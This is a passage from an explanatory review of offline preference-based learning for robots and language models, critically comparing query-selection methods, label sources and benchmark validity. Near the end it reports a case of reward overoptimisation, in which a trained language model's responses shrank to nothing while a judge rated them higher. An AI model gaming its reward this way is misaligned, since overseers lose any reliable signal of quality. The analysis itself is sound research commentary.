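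1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other clip gets a preference of 0.9.
2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets closer to its goal gets 0.7. If progress is equal, both get 0.5.
3. In the second case, the rule then moves up to 0.1 from the clip in which the robot spends more time dangerously close to pedestrians to the other clip.

A reward model trained on these labels assigns rewards to the recordings, and a standard offline algorithm computes the policy. Chen and colleagues report that their system consistently improved on existing methods, and they tried it on a real robot.

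The numbers in the rule set trade-offs that people might disagree with. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference of 0.9 for avoiding a collision corresponds to a gap of 2.2 in total reward, and the preference of 0.7 for making more progress to a gap of 0.85, so avoiding a collision is worth about 2.6 times as much. The adjustment for risk uses a function that in practice never exceeds 0.076, so it can lower 0.7 only to about 0.62. The rule therefore still ranks a clip in which the robot gets one centimetre further while brushing past everyone above one in which it keeps a polite distance, though many pedestrians would probably prefer the second.

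Automatic labels still depend on the subjective choices of the people who wrote the labelling rule, although Chen and colleagues argue that they avoid the subjectivity of human annotators. The reward model therefore learns the rule writers' preferences, not those of the pedestrians. Counting collisions and successful trips can't reveal the difference, because the rule already favours fewer collisions and more successful trips. The approach makes sense when designers can say which of two clips is better but can't easily say how much each step is worth. If they can't state a rule at all, as with a patient's comfort around a kitchen robot, the approach can't reduce the number of human labels needed.

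A model that understands images and text could follow a written instruction, such as "prefer the clip in which the cup stays upright", instead of a coded rule. Tan and colleagues used a language model in a similar way in their sepsis study. The preferences then come partly from whoever wrote the instruction and partly from the model's training, which fills in whatever the instruction leaves open. If the instruction doesn't mention speed, the model's answers may still favour fast or slow clips, even though the laboratory didn't choose that preference.

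The laboratory can test any machine labeller by asking the intended user to answer a random sample of the same queries. If the two agree on 80 pairs out of 100, the true rate of agreement is probably between 71% and 87%. Showing the user some pairs twice would help interpret that figure, since a machine can hardly be expected to match the user more often than the user gives the same answer twice.

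The kind of disagreement matters as much as its rate. Averaging over many machine labels can cancel out random mistakes, but not a consistent one, such as overlooking small spills. When the mistake is consistent, the few human answers are most useful on pairs chosen to expose it, such as a fast carry with a small spill against a slow carry with no spill.

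## How far can the reported savings be trusted?

When a method reaches a good score with ten labels, the recordings alone may account for the score, so it doesn't prove that the labels taught the machine what people want. Researchers can check by training without the labels, using a reward that contains no information about the task.

### Scores without any labels

Shin and colleagues ran this test on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection for offline reinforcement learning. They trained policies with the true rewards, with every reward set to the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. The table shows returns, averaged over three runs, for policies trained with advantage-weighted regression (AWR) on four of the datasets.

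| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay (one-legged robot, recordings from many policies) | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium (moderately skilled runner) | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D-Umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On six of the 17 datasets, an uninformative reward did at least as well as the true reward. The hopper did slightly better with a constant reward than with the true one. The mazes were different because their recordings show trips to random places, so staying close to the recorded behaviour doesn't lead to the goal.

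The usual scoring scale runs from 0 for a random policy to 100 for one trained on the true reward, which makes this problem easy to miss. On Hopper-medium-replay, the constant reward scores 108 without any labels. The scores of 97.8 for random queries and 98.4 for queries chosen by disagreement are therefore not, on their own, evidence of near-perfect preference learning.

Shin and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on the five datasets where uninformative rewards did clearly worse than the true reward. Kitchen-Complete barely qualifies. With AWR, the true reward and zero reward both score 0.3 there after rounding, and with another offline algorithm the constant reward scored 0.11 while the true reward scored 0.07. This makes OPRL's score of 158.8 with information gain on that task hard to interpret.

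The result also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah recordings from many policies, replacing the true reward with a constant lowered AWR's return only from 4138 to 3935, but lowered conservative Q-learning's from 5603 to 1145. So a dataset can be a good test of reward learning with one algorithm but not with another.

### The survival instinct

With zero reward, AWR only imitates the recordings, but a constant positive reward gives longer recordings a higher total. The hopper's recordings end when it falls, so staying upright for 200 steps earns twice as much as staying upright for 100. In effect, the constant reward favors staying upright, and AWR scored higher with it than with zero reward on all five hopper datasets.

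*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general explanation. In its example, a robot on a small grid should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stops early whenever the robot touches lava, but a robot that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to whatever lies beyond the end of a recording, so it favors paths along which the recordings continue, and these lead to the key. The algorithm found the key even when the rewards were zero, random or the reverse of the true ones, while plain imitation failed.

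Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the recorded states and actions a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it receives without leaving the recorded data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, a property of the data they call *positive bias*, the reward hardly matters.

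They tested the idea by training about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. On hopper and walker datasets where longer recordings had higher returns, the two algorithms with the strongest guarantees of pessimism usually did well even with wrong rewards. When the recordings came from many different policies, there were more ways to stay within the data, and policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate which are better, and training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

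The robot-arm laboratory could create a positive bias without noticing. If technicians delete every recording in which a cup spills, a pessimistic algorithm will tend to keep the cup upright whatever the labels are. The laboratory might then report success with ten labels even though the success came mostly from the deletions, which are also human judgements but do not appear in the query count. Li and colleagues suggest using such biases deliberately when good rewards are hard to get. They also warn that a bias can conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

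### What remains of OPRIDE's lead

Yang and colleagues compared OPRIDE with three uninformative or misleading rewards. The table adds OPRL's scores from their main experiment.

| Robot-arm task | OPRL, ten labels | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRIDE, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a coffee mug | 1.7 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Taking apart an object | 8.4 | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
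| Hammering | 16.4 | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Pushing an object | 10.6 | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Pushing an object past a wall | 7.4 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 34.3 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Sweeping | 6.8 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |
| Average | 12.2 | 36.7 | 36.2 | 17.8 | 60.2 |

OPRIDE's average is 48 points higher than OPRL's but only about 24 points higher than zero reward's, so about half of its lead over OPRL comes from OPRL being a weak baseline. On pushing an object, OPRIDE leads OPRL by 48.5 points but zero reward by only 1.6. That margin is too small to trust, because OPRIDE scored only 50.9 on the same task with ten queries in another experiment in the paper. OPRIDE beat the best of the three other rewards by less than five points on hammering, pushing and soccer, but by about 50 points on sweeping and on pushing the mug, so the policy probably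 did learn something useful from the labels on those last two tasks.

The reversed reward scored only 4.6 on pushing an object, so the recordings don't guarantee good behaviour on that task. OPRL scored 10.6, much closer to the reversed reward's score than to zero reward's 57.5, so its ten labels may have produced a reward that partly favoured the wrong behaviour.

However, the conditions may not match. The tasks and score scale are the same, and the recordings appear to be, but the OPRIDE paper gives two descriptions of the zero-reward runs. According to the main text, they used the same offline algorithm as OPRIDE. According to the appendix, they used the code and original settings of Li and colleagues. If the algorithm was different, that would explain why the zero-reward runs scored so far above imitation on pushing an object. Part of the gap between zero reward and OPRL would then come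 from the algorithm, and the table wouldn't prove that OPRL's labels did harm.

Even so, OPRL's score is a poor baseline. Matching it with a tenth of the labels means little if training with zero reward would score just as well. The OPRIDE paper attributes its method's lead over uninformative rewards to harder data. Only 5% of its trajectories came from a noisy version of a successful policy, while all of those in Li and colleagues' experiments did. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that the reward matters more when the trajectories are varied.

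### Why studies disagree about disagreement

Two of the main offline studies found that choosing queries by disagreement usually beats choosing them at random, while the OPRIDE paper found almost no benefit. The studies used different budgets, tasks, and measures of disagreement.

| Study | How it measured disagreement | Number of labels | Result compared with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Variance of the votes of seven reward models | 10 to 15 on mazes, up to 200 on HalfCheetah | Better on four of five suitable datasets |
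| Pace and colleagues | Largest difference between any two models' predicted probabilities | 30 to 108 to reach a target | 34% to 42% fewer labels on three tasks, 6% fewer on the simplest |
| Yang and colleagues | Apparently, the difference between two models' predicted rewards | 10 | Average score of 56.8 against 58.1 |

The small number of labels in the OPRIDE test is an obvious possible explanation for its result, because reward models trained on few labels differ partly by chance. But choosing queries by disagreement between reward models did well on the mazes with only 10 to 15 labels. A maze state consists of four numbers, so ten labels may be enough there but too few for a robot arm.

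Poor recordings can't be the whole explanation either. The HalfCheetah recordings came from a random policy, yet disagreement helped in both studies that used them. A preference for faster movement learned from clips of clumsy movement may still apply to skilled running, while clips of an arm moving aimlessly reveal little about how to insert a peg. The OPRIDE results also suggest that the task matters. With the same budget and recordings made in the same way, disagreement raised the score for closing a door from 72.3 to 88.3 but lowered the score for closing a tap from 59.4 to 48.7.

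The measure of disagreement may matter too. A rule based on differences in predicted reward can select a pair for which both models predict the same winner by different margins. Using only two models also provides little evidence about which predictions are uncertain. The OPRIDE result is therefore weak evidence against vote counting with seven models.

The positive results also have problems. Selecting queries by disagreement beat selecting them at random on 10 of the other 11 datasets that Shin and colleagues tested, but on most of these, uninformative rewards already did well. With conservative Q-learning, disagreement did worse than random selection on both mazes and on the hopper.

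A larger test also gave mixed results. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two ways of choosing queries on 12 D4RL tasks, with 12 runs per task. For the paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, random queries did better overall, which the paper attributes to very poor results on two tasks, one involving a robot hand and a pen, the other a large maze. More runs reduce the effect of luck, but an average over tasks can still hide large differences between them. The robot-arm laboratory therefore can't assume that choosing queries by disagreement will reduce the number of labels it needs by a third.

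### Programs and people as labellers

Synthetic labellers make these experiments affordable, and researchers can program them to make mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts several kinds of imperfect labeller from the *B-Pref* benchmark. One gives more weight to the end of a clip, one reverses its answer with a fixed probability, one skips some queries, and one rates similar clips as equal. But all of them start from a score that a program can calculate, and a person may care about something that score leaves out, such as whether a movement looks threatening.

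Shin and colleagues compared selection rules in the larger maze using real labels from six participants. Each person answered 100 random queries in advance, and the program then trained on 15 of those answers, picked either at random or by disagreement. With everyone's answers pooled, disagreement gave a return of 122.6 and random choice gave 122.5, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Zero and constant rewards had scored below 35 with the same algorithm, so people's answers clearly helped. All six participants also taught a robot to circle an open maze.

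The study gives no evidence that choosing queries carefully saves human effort. When the program used each person's answers separately, random selection averaged 119.8 and selection by disagreement averaged 117.3. Disagreement scored higher for only two of the six people, and by just 0.01 for one of them. Shin and colleagues suggest that selection needs a larger pool of queries. But their participants had already answered all 600 queries, so even a clearly higher score for disagreement would not have saved them any work.

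More recent comparisons cover more tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human labels on seven datasets. Almost all of the drop came from two walker datasets, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On four robot-arm datasets, labels from four people without a robotics background worked about as well as synthetic labels. But two of those datasets have identical scores and spreads for synthetic labels, so one entry may be a copying error.

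Close agreement between human and synthetic labels can also be misleading. On the hopper dataset in that comparison, human labels led to a score of 109.3 and synthetic labels to 105.7. But Shin and colleagues had found that a constant reward nearly matched the true one on hopper recordings of the same kind. If the policy barely depends on the reward, switching from synthetic to human labels will barely change the score.

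Many studies with human labels also reuse the same labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes two widely used collections, in which domain experts followed written criteria to compare clips of 100 steps. Most datasets in these collections have 100 pairs of clips, and two have 500. Results on them show how well each new method learns from the same few informed, carefully instructed labellers.

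*Subspace Inference* suggests that crowdsourced answers may also mix several conflicting preferences, which a single reward model struggles to capture. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues found that people's answers contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time in two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, which is worse than chance. They call the labels exceptionally noisy, but the people may also have judged by standards that the reward leaves out.

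Their method nevertheless scored well on both datasets. A learner that followed these labels perfectly would disagree with the true reward on most comparisons, so much of the performance probably came from the recordings and the pretraining. When Yang and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels on a four-legged robot, all the preference-based methods did worse as the error rate approached 50%. Scores on the pen datasets may therefore not measure how well a method learns from people. Running the same method with zero reward would help settle this.

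OPRIDE's Atari experiment involved 15 people, more than either the maze study or the robot-arm comparison, but it had no synthetic labels to compare with theirs. None of these experiments shows that a saving measured with synthetic labels will be equally large with human labels.

### What query counts leave out

A reported query count may include only the queries that a selection rule chose, and omit the random ones labeled at the start. On HalfCheetah, OPRL started with 50 random pairs and added ten per round, so it used 200 labels in total over 15 rounds of selection.

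Query counts also don't include tuning, which relies on simulator scores that the robot-arm laboratory wouldn't have. On HalfCheetah, selecting queries by disagreement scored 31.1, 41.6 or 32.5 when each round added 5, 10 or 20 queries, respectively. Shin and colleagues note that they had tuned other settings for ten queries per round. Random queries scored 34.2 at ten per round, so round size affected the score more than the choice between disagreement and random queries did.

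The count also leaves out computing time. OPRIDE needed about an hour of training per task on one graphics card to learn from ten answers. At the speed measured in the Car Racing study, a person could give ten answers in little more than a minute and 100 in about 12 minutes.

The main offline studies averaged scores over only three to six runs, which makes all of these comparisons uncertain. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 10 between runs, then with three runs per method the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 8, so even a lead of 15 points could be luck. With the same variation, detecting a real difference of 5 points at two standard errors would take 32 runs of each method.

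### A fair test

A fair test would first check that the reward affects performance. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one. Researchers could then rescale the scores so that 0 is the best score from an uninformative reward and 100 is the score from the true reward, and drop any dataset where those two scores are close. They would need to use the same algorithm and settings throughout, which may not have been the case in the OPRIDE comparison.

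To measure the value of a selection rule, researchers should change only the rule and keep the initial random labels, reward models and offline algorithm the same. They should plot performance against the total number of labels, starting at zero and including initial, pooled and skipped queries. A full curve shows whether a rule helps at 10 labels, at 100 or not at all, while a single budget can favour one method by chance. The datasets should range from mostly poor to mostly competent behaviour, and researchers should tune each method's settings on separate tasks with equal effort.

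Synthetic labels are still useful for the many runs that such a test needs. Results from human labels should be reported beside them, as in *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which gives separate scores for crowdsourced and synthetic labels with each of three offline algorithms. But in a human study, researchers should run each selection rule while the person is present, so that the person answers the queries it selects, and record the total time, including waiting.

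The participants should also compare the final policies without knowing which method produced each one. If they prefer the policy with the lower benchmark score, the benchmark's reward poorly reflected what they wanted.

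## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained on preferences?

Developers also train chatbots on comparisons of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, a whole response is one action, and the offline dataset is a fixed pool of unlabeled response pairs. Nothing happens after the response, so there are no dynamics to learn, and the label gap is the only one of the two sources of error in the earlier bounds that remains.

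Trying out new behaviour is also much easier than with robots or patients, because a language model can write eight new responses in seconds and nobody has to act on them. Restricting queries to an old pool is therefore optional, but it can still be sensible, because human labels are slow to collect and training would have to wait for them after every update. Existing labels don't help with new text either. *ActiveDPO* (2025), a paper on choosing response pairs, points out that responses from an updated model have no human labels in the original dataset.

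Most of the studies below use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on labels without fitting a separate reward model. Suppose the trained model is k₁ times as likely as the original to give response 1, and k₂ times as likely to give response 2. DPO takes the difference in reward to be β × ln(k₁/k₂), where β is a setting, and puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is 0.5 and k₁/k₂ is 7.4, the difference is 1.0. Offline DPO uses a fixed pool of pairs, while online DPO has the current model write new pairs in each round.

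### What a fixed pool costs

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for every method that learns from n random pairs written by the original model. They assume that each response has known features, and that a weighted sum of these determines how much more or less likely the target model is to give it. Leaving out constants and the number of features, the error in the learned weights is, in the worst case, at least about

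√(C / n),

where C measures coverage. Suppose the target model cites a source in half of its responses and the original model does so in one of 1,000. The variance of this feature is then about 250 times as large in the target's responses as in the original's. C is the largest such ratio over all combinations of features, for the least favourable original model within a distance R of the target. It can grow exponentially with R. If C is ten times as large, reaching the same error takes ten times as many labels.

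The proof uses one prompt with a short list of possible responses. The target model gives them all about equally often, but the original model gives one of them almost every time. If that response has a probability of 94% and ten others share the remaining 6%, about 88% of pairs sampled from the original model contain the same response twice, and labels on those pairs provide no information.

A program could discard those pairs without asking anyone. So this lower bound, like the earlier one for random pairs of trajectories, does not rule out using far fewer queries by selecting pairs carefully, provided the pool contains some good responses.

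### Why sampling from the current model can help

In the example with sources, 1,000 pairs from the original model contain only about two responses that cite a source. If training on those labels raises the rate to one response in ten, the next 1,000 pairs will contain about 200 such responses, and the variance ratio will fall from 250 to about 3. Each update makes the next batch of labels more informative, which Kim and colleagues call the *coverage improvement principle*.

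The first step still depends on luck because the first batch comes from the original model either way, so both routes need about C labels before learning gets going. After that, to reach an error of ε, a fixed pool needs about C/ε² labels, while online DPO needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch as large as C or R²/ε², whichever is greater. The table shows an example with C = 1,000 and R = 5, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

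| Target error | Labels with a fixed pool | Labels with new responses each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 1,600,000 |

Kim and colleagues describe the difference as exponential, but this refers only to the extra labels needed because of poor coverage. At high accuracy, the number of labels grows with 1/ε² on both routes. The constants also matter, since one factor in the proof of the online result is 52e⁴, or about 2,800, when the rewards are scaled so that βR = 1. The table therefore shows how the number of labels needed grows, but a developer can't use it to work out how many to buy.

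A well-designed fixed set can remove the dependence on C. Kim and colleagues analyse another method that takes half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that varies every feature. Two rounds are then enough. However, computing that distribution requires solving a design problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is hard for open-ended text.

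Their experiments compare training on new responses with training on a fixed pool, but without the same number of labels for each. In a summarisation test where a larger reward model supplied all the labels, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters improved steadily over five rounds of online DPO, with new labels in every round. A copy trained for five passes over the first round's pairs soon stopped improving and then got worse.

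On general chat, Kim and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and again used a reward model for the labels. They measured how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. The starting model won 32.0% of the time. Three passes of offline DPO raised this to 41.3%, and three rounds of online DPO raised it to 45.4%. After one round, online DPO reached only 39.8%, so its final lead of four points may come as much from extra labels as from better coverage. Extra labels cost almost nothing when a program supplies them, but a team paying people for labels would need a comparison at equal budgets.

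### Which pairs in a pool to label

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, take the pool as given and ask which pairs to label. Their goal is to predict the better response in every pair, with high probability, from as few labels as possible. To do this, they divide the labels among the pairs so as to minimise the largest value in the pool of

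(uncertainty about the difference in reward) / (size of the difference in reward).

Older designs minimise only the largest uncertainty. But an error of 1 in the estimated difference between two responses can change the winner if the true difference is 0.1, though not if it is 2. Since the true differences are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from an initial set of labels. It then works in rounds, setting aside pairs with a clear winner and concentrating on the rest.

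Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule. For each pair, the program computes a confidence interval, the estimated difference plus or minus a margin of error D, and scores the pair by

D − |estimated difference|.

The score is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning either response could still be better. The program queries the pair with the highest score. The table compares three invented pairs.

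| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 2.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Winner unknown | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Near tie | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would choose the top pair, whose winner is already known. *Uncertainty sampling*, a common rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, would choose the near tie. The greedy rule chooses the middle pair.

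Earlier guarantees for this problem are mostly worst-case, so they give the same number of labels for an easy pool as for a hard one with the same number of features. The main algorithm's guarantee is *instance-dependent*, which means that the number falls when the pairs are easy to tell apart. Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A rule based only on uncertainty queries all the pairs almost equally until it has settled the hardest, which takes about d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops querying each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

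The general guarantee is much less practical. For 100 pairs with 15 features each and 95% confidence, the printed formula requires about five million labels for the initial estimate alone. Zhao and Jun used 75 in an experiment of that size with artificial data.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on real data by hiding the labels in existing datasets and revealing them in batches of 50. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from Gemma 2, a language model whose own weights stayed fixed. On a dataset of human judgements collected by the AI company Anthropic, the reward model predicted unseen preferences more accurately, on average over 50 runs, when the greedy rule chose the labels than when random selection or any of four active rules did. The greedy rule also did best on a second dataset, but on a third, uncertainty sampling eventually caught up. Zhao and Jun show these results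 as curves and don't state how many labels the rule saved.

They also tested whether the reward models could pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen responses. The greedy rule scored higher than all five alternatives at three label budgets, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

As with robots, trying to rank every pair correctly can waste labels on near ties and on comparisons between poor responses. If two responses in the pool were exactly tied, no number of labels would be enough to rank every pair. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should also rank the second-best response above the third. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

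### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the language models themselves and compared active with random selection at equal label budgets. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and sets of 10,000 examples for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The current model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the selection rule decided which pairs to label. All the labels came from reward models or from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, not from people.

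The table shows five of the 27 comparisons, each averaged over three runs. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The change in accuracy is in percentage points and covers seven standard tests of general ability.

| Task, model and source of labels | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Change in accuracy: random | Change in accuracy: active |
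|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork reward model | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver reward model | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa reward model | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

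Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already so relevant and varied that it can learn well from random pairs.

The main exception is the Gemma-2B row, where some runs with random pairs collapsed but none with active selection did. In one collapse the paper describes, the average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing, yet the win rate rose above 70% because the judge was rewarding empty responses. This is reward overoptimisation. Active selection was not a dependable safeguard, however, since the large average loss in the bottom row occurred with it and not with random pairs.

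The study tested only one active selection rule, which first picks the prompts where the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Zhao and Jun's rule does nearly the opposite in the second step, because a large estimated difference lowers a pair's score. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about their method. The final scores don't show whether active selection would have helped with a few hundred labels instead of thousands. Oh and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds for models ten times as large.

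Success with one language model may not carry over to another. In *ActiveDPO*'s experiments, a competing active rule performed well on a Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama-2.

Active selection also took more computing time. In the study by Oh and colleagues, each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. *ActiveDPO* argues that good human labels usually cost far more than the computing needed to choose them. That would justify the extra three minutes per cycle if active selection reduced the number of labels needed, but in most of these comparisons random pairs gave at least as high a win rate with the same number of labels.
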